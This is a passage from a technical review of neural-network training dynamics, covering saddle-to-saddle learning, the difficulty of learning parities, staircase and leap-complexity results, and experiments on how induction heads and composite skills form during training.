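The equations behind these models predate the interest in circuits. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved them for deep linear networks, whose units add up their inputs and pass on the sum unchanged. A single layer of weights can compute anything such a network can, but training the deep network is still complicated because its output depends on the product of the layers' weights.

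Saxe and colleagues split the task into modes, each of which links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output with a certain strength *s*. For suitable starting weights, the modes don't affect one another, and each follows the equations of the two-weight network with *s* in place of 1. If the product of a mode's two weights starts at *p*₀, the time until the mode is half learned is

(1/2*s*) × ln((*s* − *p*₀)/*p*₀).

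Stronger modes are learned first. With *p*₀ at 0.0001, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at time 4.6, one of strength 0.5 at 8.5 and one of strength 0.1 at about 35. The loss falls in steps, even though all three modes grow from the beginning.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items whose 1,000 features followed a branching hierarchy. The formula matched linear networks with small random starting weights reasonably well, and also networks with nonlinear units. They cautioned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

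They also found that depth does not have to cause a long plateau. When they chose the starting weights so that signals passed through all the layers at nearly full strength, training time on handwritten digits stopped growing with depth, in networks of up to 100 layers. In the product calculation, too, starting the three weights at 0.5 instead of 0.01 cuts the wait from 99 to about 1.

### Training from saddle to saddle

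A saddle is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. The point where all weights are zero is often a saddle. A network that starts near it stays there for a while and then moves away quickly, possibly towards another saddle with a lower loss. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training. For linear networks with two layers of weights, a theorem in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) states that at every plateau the network makes the best use of the modes it has learned so far. The time spent near a saddle grows logarithmically as the starting weights are made smaller, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time.

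*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to other networks with a single hidden layer. Dormant units have tiny weights and contribute almost nothing to the output. A dormant unit's utility measures how well its output matches the error left by the active units. During a plateau, dormant units mostly change direction to increase their utility and grow only slowly. The first unit whose accumulated utility reaches a certain threshold becomes active, the loss drops, and the active units readjust. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utilities of the units that are still dormant, and the process repeats.

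This makes precise kh's suggestion that circuits change each other's usefulness. Kunin and colleagues applied the method to modular addition and predicted that the network learns waves of different frequencies in order of their strength in the target. Waves of nearly equal strength should therefore appear at nearly the same time. That might help explain why the low-hanging fruit researchers often saw two or three circuits form together, though their networks were different from those Kunin and colleagues studied.

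The same pattern appears in several kinds of network, whether the units are neurons, image filters or attention heads. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that the best solution for a small network is usually also a saddle in a larger one, because the larger network can behave exactly like the smaller one. For example, two units with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical, so they act as one. Training can then move from a solution with one effective unit to one with two, and so on.

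A loss that falls in steps is not evidence that later units build on earlier ones. In the networks with one hidden layer, a new unit reduces the error that the others have left, but it doesn't take their output as its input. The independent modes that Saxe and colleagues describe don't even affect one another's growth.

The arrangement of the network's weights also matters. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a result for two forms of simplified attention. In one, the loss drops sharply once, while the other learns the main patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

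### How far the models reach

For deeper networks, the strongest results concern the first escape. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove that the waits in the table carry over to a broad class of networks with smooth nonlinear units. The wait depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total depth. As those starting weights shrink, the wait stays the same with one such layer, grows logarithmically with two, and grows as a power of the inverse starting size with three or more. For each number of small layers, they fitted one constant at a single starting size, and the formula then predicted the waits at other sizes, including in tests on images of digits and objects.

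Their theorem applies only when the inputs have some simple correlation with the right answer, which parity tasks of more than one bit lack. The wait is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation, and it grew as predicted when Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features of the target so that their contributions nearly cancelled. In their networks, which output a single number, several features of the target grow together and leave the saddle at once, so the first escape doesn't always involve just one feature.

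Less is known theoretically about training after the network escapes the first saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have observed several successive plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but its analysis covers only the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof for all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same kinds of network can also train smoothly from different starting weights.

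These models show that parts can grow steadily while the loss stays flat, even when each part is useless alone. They can't show that any particular circuit in a real network formed this way, because a part with a small use of its own would also produce a plateau and a drop, only sooner, as in the chain with the extra pushes. A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out parts that are useless alone, since many S-curves at different times can add up to a smooth curve, as in the rank-100 experiment. Telling these cases apart requires measurements inside the network during the plateau.

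## Theorems on what can be learned one step at a time

The product models fix in advance which weights belong together. In ordinary training, a network also has to learn which few of its many inputs matter. For some simple tasks, theorists have worked out how much longer this takes when no intermediate result is useful. The tasks are artificial, mostly functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, but theorists can choose exactly which partial answers lower the loss.

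### Why parity is hard

Suppose each example has 100 random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, x₁x₂x₃. The label is −1 when an odd number of the three bits are −1, so this is a parity task. The network starts with no information about which three bits matter, and there are 161,700 possible triples.

Thirty examples almost always contain enough information to identify the right triple, because a wrong triple agrees with the label on only about half of them. But a partly right guess scores 0, the same as a useless one. The score is the product of the guess and the label, averaged over all inputs, and a perfect guess scores 1. For the guess x₁x₂, the product with the label is x₃, because the square of any bit is 1, and x₃ averages 0. The guess x₁x₂x₄ has two of the three bits right, but its score is the average of x₃x₄, which is also 0.

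Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook procedure for solving linear equations, avoids this problem and finds a parity quickly if every label is correct. It fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly like d^k, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant bits.

### A faint signal in the first gradient

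Neural networks can nevertheless learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits among 10 to 30 inputs. Each of their fifteen main set-ups had at least one step size at which at least a fifth of runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. In most set-ups the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

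The timing of the runs suggests that random search did not produce that pattern. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that shared their starting weights also finished at similar times, even when their random batches differed.

A single ReLU unit is enough to show what guides the training. Suppose the unit has 101 inputs, each +1 or −1 and each with weight 1, and the label is x₁x₂. With a simplified loss equal to minus the label times the output, the push on the weight of xᵢ is the average of label × xᵢ over all examples, counting those that don't activate the unit as zero. For x₁, label × x₁ is just x₂. The unit is active when most bits are +1, and in those examples x₂ is slightly more likely to be +1 than −1, so the push is about 0.040. For an irrelevant bit such as x₃, the average is of x₁x₂x₃, and the push is only about −0.0004.

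The two relevant weights therefore stand out by a factor of about a hundred. With a four-bit parity, the pushes are about 0.0004 on the relevant weights and about 0.00001 on the others. Noise in an average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a signal a hundred times weaker takes about 10,000 times as many examples. In general, the signal shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows like d^(k−1).

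So there is a slope even though no smaller set of bits predicts the label. A unit that gives x₁ and x₂ slightly more weight than the other inputs matches the label slightly better than one that weights all inputs equally. Such a unit is a useful part only in a loose sense, since the benefit comes from its response to all 101 bits at once and is far too small to show in the loss curve.

Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can use this signal to learn parities of an even number of bits in two-layer ReLU networks. The theorem requires special starting weights and batches of about d^k examples, large enough that the relevant bits emerge in a single step. It doesn't cover the paper's successful runs with small batches and ordinary starting weights.

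They also analyze an idealized network that multiplies *k* weighted sums, each over a separate block of inputs with one relevant bit. On average, only the relevant weights move, each at a rate set by the product of the others, as in the chain of weights. For parities of three or more bits with many inputs, they prove that the network's error rate is above 49 percent for almost all of its training time.

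In ordinary networks, the evidence for such hidden progress is empirical. The weights on relevant inputs grew while the loss was flat, and the loss fell once they exceeded all the weights on irrelevant inputs. In a network with a single unit with a sine activation, the gap between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs also tended to widen during training, which the theory does not yet explain.

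### Statistical queries

In a statistical query, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average over all examples, with an error up to some tolerance, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent nearly fits this description, because a gradient is an average over examples and using a random batch adds error to it.

Suppose each query takes values between −1 and 1, and the answers can be wrong by 0.1. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of the 161,700 three-bit parities can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it. For every other parity, 0 is an acceptable answer, so an answer of 0 rules out at most 100 candidates. In the worst case, the learner needs more than 1,600 queries.

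More accurate answers can reduce the number of queries needed. With a tolerance of about 0.0025, a single query could in principle respond to every candidate, but reaching that accuracy by averaging over random examples takes about 160,000 of them. The learner therefore needs either many queries or many examples. For a fixed level of noise, the number of queries grows at least as fast as d^k, whatever the network's architecture.

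In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved that when the target is a random parity, the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity it is. Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that this does not prove SGD must fail. Small batches give SGD access to something close to individual examples, which statistical queries don't provide. Abbe and Sandon showed that, from carefully constructed starting weights, SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The construction doesn't depend on which parity is the target, but it is far from how people train networks in practice. To exclude such cases, later theorems and conjectures assume regular architectures and starting weights.

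### Staircases

The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depends on the same three bits as x₁x₂x₃ and contains that product, but it also contains two simpler terms.

If the loss is the average squared error, a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 3. Learning x₁ cuts this to 2, adding x₁x₂ cuts it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ brings it to 0. Learning each term also makes the next one easier to find. The target has no correlation with x₂ over all examples, but among examples where x₁ is +1, the target equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, and its correlation with x₂ is 1. A unit that already responds to x₁ is active mostly in such examples, so its x₂ weight gets a strong gradient. Once the unit responds to both bits, its x₃ weight gets a strong gradient for the same reason.

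The pure parity offers no such help. Among examples where x₁ is +1, its label is x₂x₃, which still has no correlation with x₂.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) turned this into a general condition in *The merged-staircase property*. Every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of distinct products of inputs. The function has the merged-staircase property if we can order these products so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared in an earlier product. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property because all four inputs can appear on their own before the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃ and x₄ appear only in x₃x₄, so that product always adds two new inputs.

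Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning from a number of examples proportional to *d*. The exceptions are functions that have the property but whose coefficients are balanced in a way that stalls training. The theorem covers very wide two-layer networks that see each example once, and functions that depend on a fixed number of inputs.

### Leap complexity

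If a target lacks the property, how hard it is to learn depends on how many new inputs must be learned at once. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this with a function's leap complexity. Each ordering of the function's products has a largest number of new inputs that any one product adds. The leap complexity is the smallest of these numbers over all orderings. It is 3 for x₁x₂x₃ and 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

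They conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps. Each step takes about *d* operations per unit, so the total computing time is about d^max(leap, 2). The table gives these figures for 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column is for methods that only reweight a fixed set of features. These methods need at least about d^D examples for a target whose largest product has *D* inputs.

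| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Computing time | Examples with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^12 |

Adding one intermediate term to the six-bit parity cuts the expected number of steps by a factor of a million. Methods with fixed features do not benefit from the extra term, so the reduction must come from features that the network builds during training.

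In one simulation with 100 inputs, the target had products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The loss fell in stages as the network learned the products in order. Their leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the learning times roughly matched the conjecture, at about d, d^3, d^3 and d^4 steps.

The proofs cover less than the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove the scaling for two-layer networks with smooth units and normally distributed inputs instead of ±1 inputs. The targets are nested products in which each step adds at least two inputs. The proof applies to training one layer at a time with an artificial limit on the size of the weights, although ordinary SGD worked without these changes in their experiments. Abbe and colleagues also prove that, for ±1 inputs, methods need at least about d^leap queries if they use labels only through statistical queries about the label times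 some function of the input. Labels enter the gradient of a squared loss in this way, but the bound doesn't strictly apply to SGD on single examples.

Leap complexity also counts only new inputs, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to combine them into the right circuit. For example, a target could contain every relevant bit as a separate term, plus a product of many of those bits. Its leap is 1 because the network can identify each bit from its separate term, but the network must still form the large product. Abbe and colleagues note that this may be hard when the number of relevant bits is large. Their conjecture avoids the problem by keeping that number fixed.

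### Targets that need several layers

Real circuits combine earlier results as well as raw inputs. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied data with a fractal structure, which deep networks can represent efficiently and shallow ones can't. They proved that gradient-based training of a deep network is likely to fail when most of the data depends on the finest details. For at least some of these distributions, success depends on whether a shallower network can approximate the answer well. They conjectured that this holds in general. If it does, training can learn the full solution only when a rough version is useful too.

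Barak and colleagues found a small counterexample. Their units square a weighted sum, so a single layer of them can only multiply bits in pairs. A four-bit parity needs two layers. The lower one forms pair products such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and the upper one multiplies them. Neither pair product is correlated with the label, and if the lower layer trains alone, its average gradient is exactly zero. Yet when the layers trained together, all ten runs learned four-bit parities among up to 30 inputs within 20,000 steps.

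The upper layer makes the gradient for one lower unit depend on the outputs of the others, so a faint version of x₃x₄ can help x₁x₂ grow. As in the two-weight network, each part is useful only to the extent that the other exists. Such circuits are therefore possible, but this example is tiny.

The difficulty can grow quickly in a somewhat larger task. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on sets of *k* images, each containing a straight line tilted one way or the other, with the parity of the tilts as the label. With only this combined label, training worked for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. With labels for the individual images as well, 2,500 steps were enough. The final circuit needs the same tilt detectors in both cases, but a single detector is useful only with the individual labels, because detecting one tilt doesn't help to predict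 the parity of several.

Easier examples can replace intermediate labels. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang et al., 2025) trained transformers to apply functions one after another. A five-layer transformer learned to compose 16 functions in five stages, training on chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 functions. Each stage took two gradient steps, which updated different weights of a single layer and brought the loss on that stage's chains down to zero.

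A strict schedule was unnecessary. A four-layer transformer learned four-function chains from a uniform mixture of chains of length one, two and four, whereas one trained only on chains of length four failed. A chain of four is two chains of two in a row, so a layer that handles chains of two is a natural part of the solution. Because the mixture includes chains of two, that layer also lowers the loss directly.

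Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, extend staircases to targets whose terms combine earlier terms. With eight inputs, for example, the target contains

- the pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈
- the fours x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈
- the product of all eight inputs.

With more inputs, the target has more levels, and each level doubles the size of the products. Ren and colleagues prove that networks of any fixed depth, with smooth units and weights of moderate size, can't approximate such targets once the number of inputs is large enough. A network that gains a layer with each doubling can learn them in polynomial time.

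At each layer, the procedure forms products of at most two of the inputs and terms it already has, and fits a weight for each product to the target. It sets small weights to zero and passes the remaining terms to the next layer. With 64 inputs, it considers about 8,000 candidates per layer, out of roughly 10^19 possible products. The search stays small because every level of the target lowers the loss by an equal share. For the same reason, a shallow network can learn the lower levels, so the result doesn't refute the idea that a deep network needs a useful shallow approximation to start from.

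This is almost a literal version of the argument that training keeps whatever lowers the loss and builds on it. But Ren and colleagues designed the procedure to do the keeping and discarding, to multiply terms, and to train one layer at a time. We don't yet know whether ordinary gradient descent on a standard network does the same for these targets.

### Functions that networks can represent but not learn

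In all these tasks, learning becomes hard when intermediate results stop being useful. Pseudorandom functions are an extreme case. Each is a compact program with a secret key, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones.

A network can represent such a function without being enormous. Any program that runs in a reasonable time corresponds to a reasonably small circuit of logic gates. One gate, NAND, is enough to build all the others. It outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. For inputs *a* and *b* that are 0 or 1, a single ReLU computes it:

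NAND(*a*, *b*) = 1 − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

Someone who knows the key can therefore set the weights by hand, gate by gate.

Suppose that some training method could efficiently learn the function from examples, well enough to predict new outputs better than chance. Given an unknown source of outputs, we could train a network on some of them and check its predictions on the rest. The network would beat chance if the source were the pseudorandom function, but no network can beat chance on unseen inputs if the source is truly random. Training would therefore efficiently distinguish the two, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. This is why Furman could say that such a training method would break cryptography.

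The argument applies to every efficient learning method, including those that don't use gradients. Noiseless parity is different, because Gaussian elimination solves it easily. The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Each gate is simple. If the training data also included every gate's output, a learner could work out each gate by checking pairs of earlier values. The function becomes unlearnable when the data includes only the final output, because an efficient learner then has no usable evidence that any intermediate gate is right.

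### Later layers can correct earlier ones

Ren and colleagues' procedure finishes each layer before starting the next, whereas ordinary training changes all layers at once. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that this difference matters because lower layers can't learn exactly the right features until higher layers have formed.

Their example is a network that has to learn

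x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would use the result to build the rest. But a lower layer trained alone fits as much of the whole target as it can. It might instead learn (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes in some x₃ to approximate a term the layer can't represent. If its weights then freeze, every later layer has to use the distorted feature.

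When the layers train together, the higher layer gradually learns the complicated term. That removes the term from the remaining error, so approximating it in the lower layer no longer reduces the error, and the lower layer's feature moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They prove that it happens in certain deep networks of squaring units, and that a variant of SGD can then learn the whole target in polynomial time. The error left in a lower layer's features depends on how much the layers that are still untrained contribute to the target.

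They saw a similar effect in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They first trained only the bottom layer for 80 passes through the data, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers, the bottom layer's features improved again. In other image networks of moderate width, training one layer at a time stopped improving test accuracy after about the third layer.

A part can therefore be good enough to build on long before it is finished, and the circuit built on top of it can change what the part computes. A lower layer's features at the end of training may then differ from those that first made the higher layer useful.

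The proof requires each deeper layer to contribute much less to the target than the one below it, so that the lower layers get a roughly correct start. Allen-Zhu and Li find some support for this assumption in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Networks with two hidden layers classify more than 75 percent of the images correctly, while adding an eighth layer to a seven-layer network improves accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

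## Training experiments on which parts must come first

Researchers can also study how parts form by intervening in training. They can supply a part ready-made and see whether the rest of the circuit forms sooner, or leave out the examples that teach the part and see whether the circuit still forms. They still have to ask separately whether the part formed first, whether the circuit needed it, and whether it lowered the loss on its own.

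### How an induction head works

Many of these experiments concern induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B as an example. The model should predict C next, because C followed B the first time. An attention head can find the earlier B by matching it against the current token, but the prediction depends on the token after that B, and C itself contains no information that a B came before it.

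A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies that information. At every position, it takes information from the previous position and adds it to what the network stores for the current one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token, added by the first head | none | A | B | C | A |

The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the current token and its keys from the added information. At position 5 the current token is B, so the query matches the key at position 3, where the preceding token was B. The head then copies C, the token at position 3, to the output.

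The induction head's query has nothing suitable to match unless the previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, and that information doesn't help the model continue a repeated sequence without the induction head. A previous-token head might still help with other predictions in ordinary text, since the last two tokens usually predict the next one better than the last token alone.

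### Abrupt formation and a change of architecture

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They identified induction heads by testing every head on repeated sequences of random tokens. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

The models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during the same part of training and then stayed there. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

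The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Training evidently reinforced the new circuit because it helped on average.

Since the timing could be a coincidence or have a common cause, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

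new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1).

Training sets the share *s*, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If *s* is close to 0, the key at C is nearly the key that B would have had, so a single head can find C without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and larger models acquired it sooner than they did without it.

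This is good evidence that needing information about the preceding token normally delays the circuit's formation. But the change removes the need for composition, so the experiment can't separate the time a previous-token head takes to form from the time the two heads take to adapt to each other. It also doesn't show which head forms first in an unmodified model, or whether either head alone lowers the loss.

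### Holding parts in their finished state

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) interfered with individual parts of the circuit. They trained small two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the network has to find the matching character and copy its label.

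There were five possible labels, so a blind guess would be right 20 percent of the time. The networks soon reached 50 percent by choosing between the two labels in the sequence. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. First-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training but no longer did by the end. The networks therefore learned something useful before the induction circuit formed, although it may not have been part of that circuit.

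Singh and colleagues tested the parts by replacing a component's activity with what a perfect version would produce, from the first training step onwards, while everything else trained normally. They call this clamping. They divided the circuit into a first-layer part that adds information about the preceding position, a matching part that finds the right label, and a copying part that sends that label to the output. For these tests, the second layer had only one active head.

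| Parts held in their finished state | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer part | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Smoothly, without a plateau |
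| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Close to smoothly |

The numbers measure only how long the drop lasts, not the whole time taken to learn. As in the chain of three weights, the network learns a part smoothly if the others are already in place, and a plateau appears when several parts have to develop together. Singh and colleagues planned the experiment using a similar model, in which the network learns the product of three vectors.

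Singh and colleagues presume, as Nanda does, that neither head lowers the loss alone. The clamping results are consistent with this for their task. When the first-layer part was clamped to be perfect, the loss still dropped suddenly, which suggests that this part helped little until matching and copying had also developed. But copying lowered the loss from the start when matching was clamped to be perfect.

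How much a ready-made part helps depends on what the researchers supply. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the preceding position, without also supplying the information it should pass on, made little difference. Forcing all the first-layer heads to do so slowed learning severely, probably because some of them normally help with copying. Clamping the whole first-layer part also makes the task slightly easier, because it keeps apart two kinds of information that usually overlap. The easier task may account for some of the improvement in the table.

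A ready-made part also has to fit the rest of the network. When Singh and colleagues supplied a finished first layer from another training run, the second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same random starting weights. First layers from different starting weights also contained working previous-token heads, but they stored the information in a form this second layer was less suited to using.

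An alternative to clamping is to take checkpoints from ordinary training, replace everything except copying with perfect versions, and measure the loss. Copying improves suddenly by this measure, although the clamping experiment shows that it can improve smoothly. In an ordinary run, copying gets little gradient while matching is poor. A sudden improvement in a part therefore doesn't mean that the part is hard to learn gradually.

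The full circuit forms only once its slowest part has been learned. Adding more kinds of character to the data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit.

The finished network also depended on its three previous-token heads. Removing all three reduced accuracy to about 70 percent. When they were removed but the second-layer heads kept their original attention patterns, accuracy was 99.85 percent, so the previous-token heads mainly determine where the second layer attends. No particular induction head was necessary, since each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. The experiments show fairly clearly that the parts depend on each other, but not that one has to form before another.

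Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that in a simplified transformer and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length. This fits the idea of a few interacting parts, although the three dimensions need not correspond to the three parts that Singh and colleagues clamped.

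### Strategies that compete and share parts

A part can also form because it is useful for something else. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a similar task with 12,800 kinds of character. This time each kind kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the task in two ways. It could use an induction circuit to copy the label of the matching character in the sequence, or it could recall from training which label belongs to the last character and attend to that label wherever it appeared in the sequence.

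A test with swapped labels distinguishes the in-context strategy from the recall strategy. When a sequence gives two characters each other's usual labels, the in-context strategy produces the swapped label and the recall strategy produces the usual one. The in-context strategy dominated early in training, then faded as the recall strategy took over. Both were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

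The two strategies share the second layer. Singh and colleagues took the second layer from the end of training and put it into earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved almost as before, so the layer's function must have changed little from then on. The first layer did change, as its heads attended to the preceding position during the in-context phase and later to the current position.

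Next, they trained a network on data with random labels, which only the in-context strategy can solve. The network was stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly if it was given the earlier network's second layer, taken from the end of training, when that network used the recall strategy. In-context learning therefore formed more easily when recall also worked on the training data than when only the in-context strategy did.

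The borrowed layer in this test came from a network that had used the in-context strategy earlier, so some of that strategy might have survived in its weights. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where only recall worked and borrowed second layers from its checkpoints. Layers saved between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training still enabled in-context learning. Earlier layers were presumably too undeveloped, and Singh and colleagues suspect that later ones were too specialized in recall.

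A part can therefore develop without help from a circuit and then help that circuit form. This is close to the stepping stone that the argument about useful parts requires. The experiments don't measure how much the second layer lowered the loss by itself, because it always worked together with a first layer. They also don't show that in-context learning needs help from recall, and it developed without that help in the 2024 experiments, which used only 50 kinds of character.

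The strategies also compete. When Singh and colleagues switched the recall-only network to the ordinary data at an early checkpoint, in-context learning appeared for a while, but it never appeared when they switched after recall had fully formed. So recall can help or block in-context learning, depending on how far recall has developed. They call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

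They reproduced the pattern with four vectors. The in-context strategy has an error *E*₁ that depends on the product of ***a***, ***b*** and ***c***, and the recall strategy has an error *E*₂ that depends on the product of ***d***, ***b*** and ***c***. The loss is

loss = (*E*₁ + 0.1) × *E*₂ + 0.1 × |***a***|² |***d***|².

The shared vectors ***b*** and ***c*** represent the second layer. The last term penalizes keeping both ***a*** and ***d***, which represents competition in the first layer. Because ***a*** has 20 entries and ***d*** has 160, ***a*** is faster to learn, so the in-context strategy forms first. Even when *E*₁ is zero, reducing *E*₂ can lower the loss. The loss reaches zero only when recall is perfect and ***a*** is zero.

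If the 0.1 next to *E*₁ is replaced by zero, the faster strategy has no long-run disadvantage and persists. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. In the ordinary data, the matching character was a different drawing of the same kind, which makes matching harder. When they used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. They had therefore used a simple model to predict a new result in real networks, as well as to describe the first one.

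If removing a part from a finished network lowers its accuracy, the task may still not require that part. A network with one attention layer can learn the recall strategy, but in the two-layer network, removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced recall accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 percent.

### Skills that need simpler skills

Researchers can also supply or withhold parts through the training data, rather than intervening inside the network as in the induction experiments. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a task built from four simple ones. Each simple task is to compute the parity of its own four bits out of 64, and each has a control bit that is on when the task applies. In the composite task, all four control bits are on and the answer is the parity of all 16 relevant bits.

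Forty networks trained on an equal mixture of all five tasks learned the simple tasks first, and 27 of them went on to learn the composite task within 2 billion examples, most within 200 million. None of 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples. The mixed training worked better even though only a fifth of its examples came from the composite task.

One explanation is that the first of the two hidden layers in the networks above computes the four simple parities and the second computes the parity of those four results. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they took longer. Extra width didn't make up for the missing layer. When Michaud and colleagues widened the single layer to match the deeper network's number of weights, only 16 of 40 succeeded.

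But 19 of 40 is far better than none. As Michaud and colleagues note, networks with one hidden layer can't compose early-layer features in later layers, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way, perhaps by identifying the relevant bits. There are about 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. In terms of leap complexity, the simple tasks introduce the 16 bits in groups of four, and the composite task adds no new ones. A network could benefit from this without using any finished parity circuit as an input.

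The network learned the simple skills first, and within the training budget it learned the composite skill only when it was also trained on the simple ones. Each simple skill lowered the loss by itself, but only because Michaud and colleagues put examples of it in the data, since knowing part of a parity doesn't help to predict the whole. The result supports the claim that useful intermediate steps help, but it doesn't show that ordinary data contain such steps.

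### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Intermediate steps can also come from another network. In distillation, a "student" network trains to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, usually one that has finished training. In progressive distillation, the student trains on the outputs of a series of checkpoints saved during the teacher's training.

In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained student networks with 100 hidden units to imitate a teacher with 50,000. The task was to compute the parity of six bits out of 100. Each student trained for a million steps on the outputs of one teacher checkpoint, then switched to the finished teacher. The three checkpoints came from around the teacher's sudden improvement, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the student that started with the middle checkpoint reached 100 percent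 accuracy.

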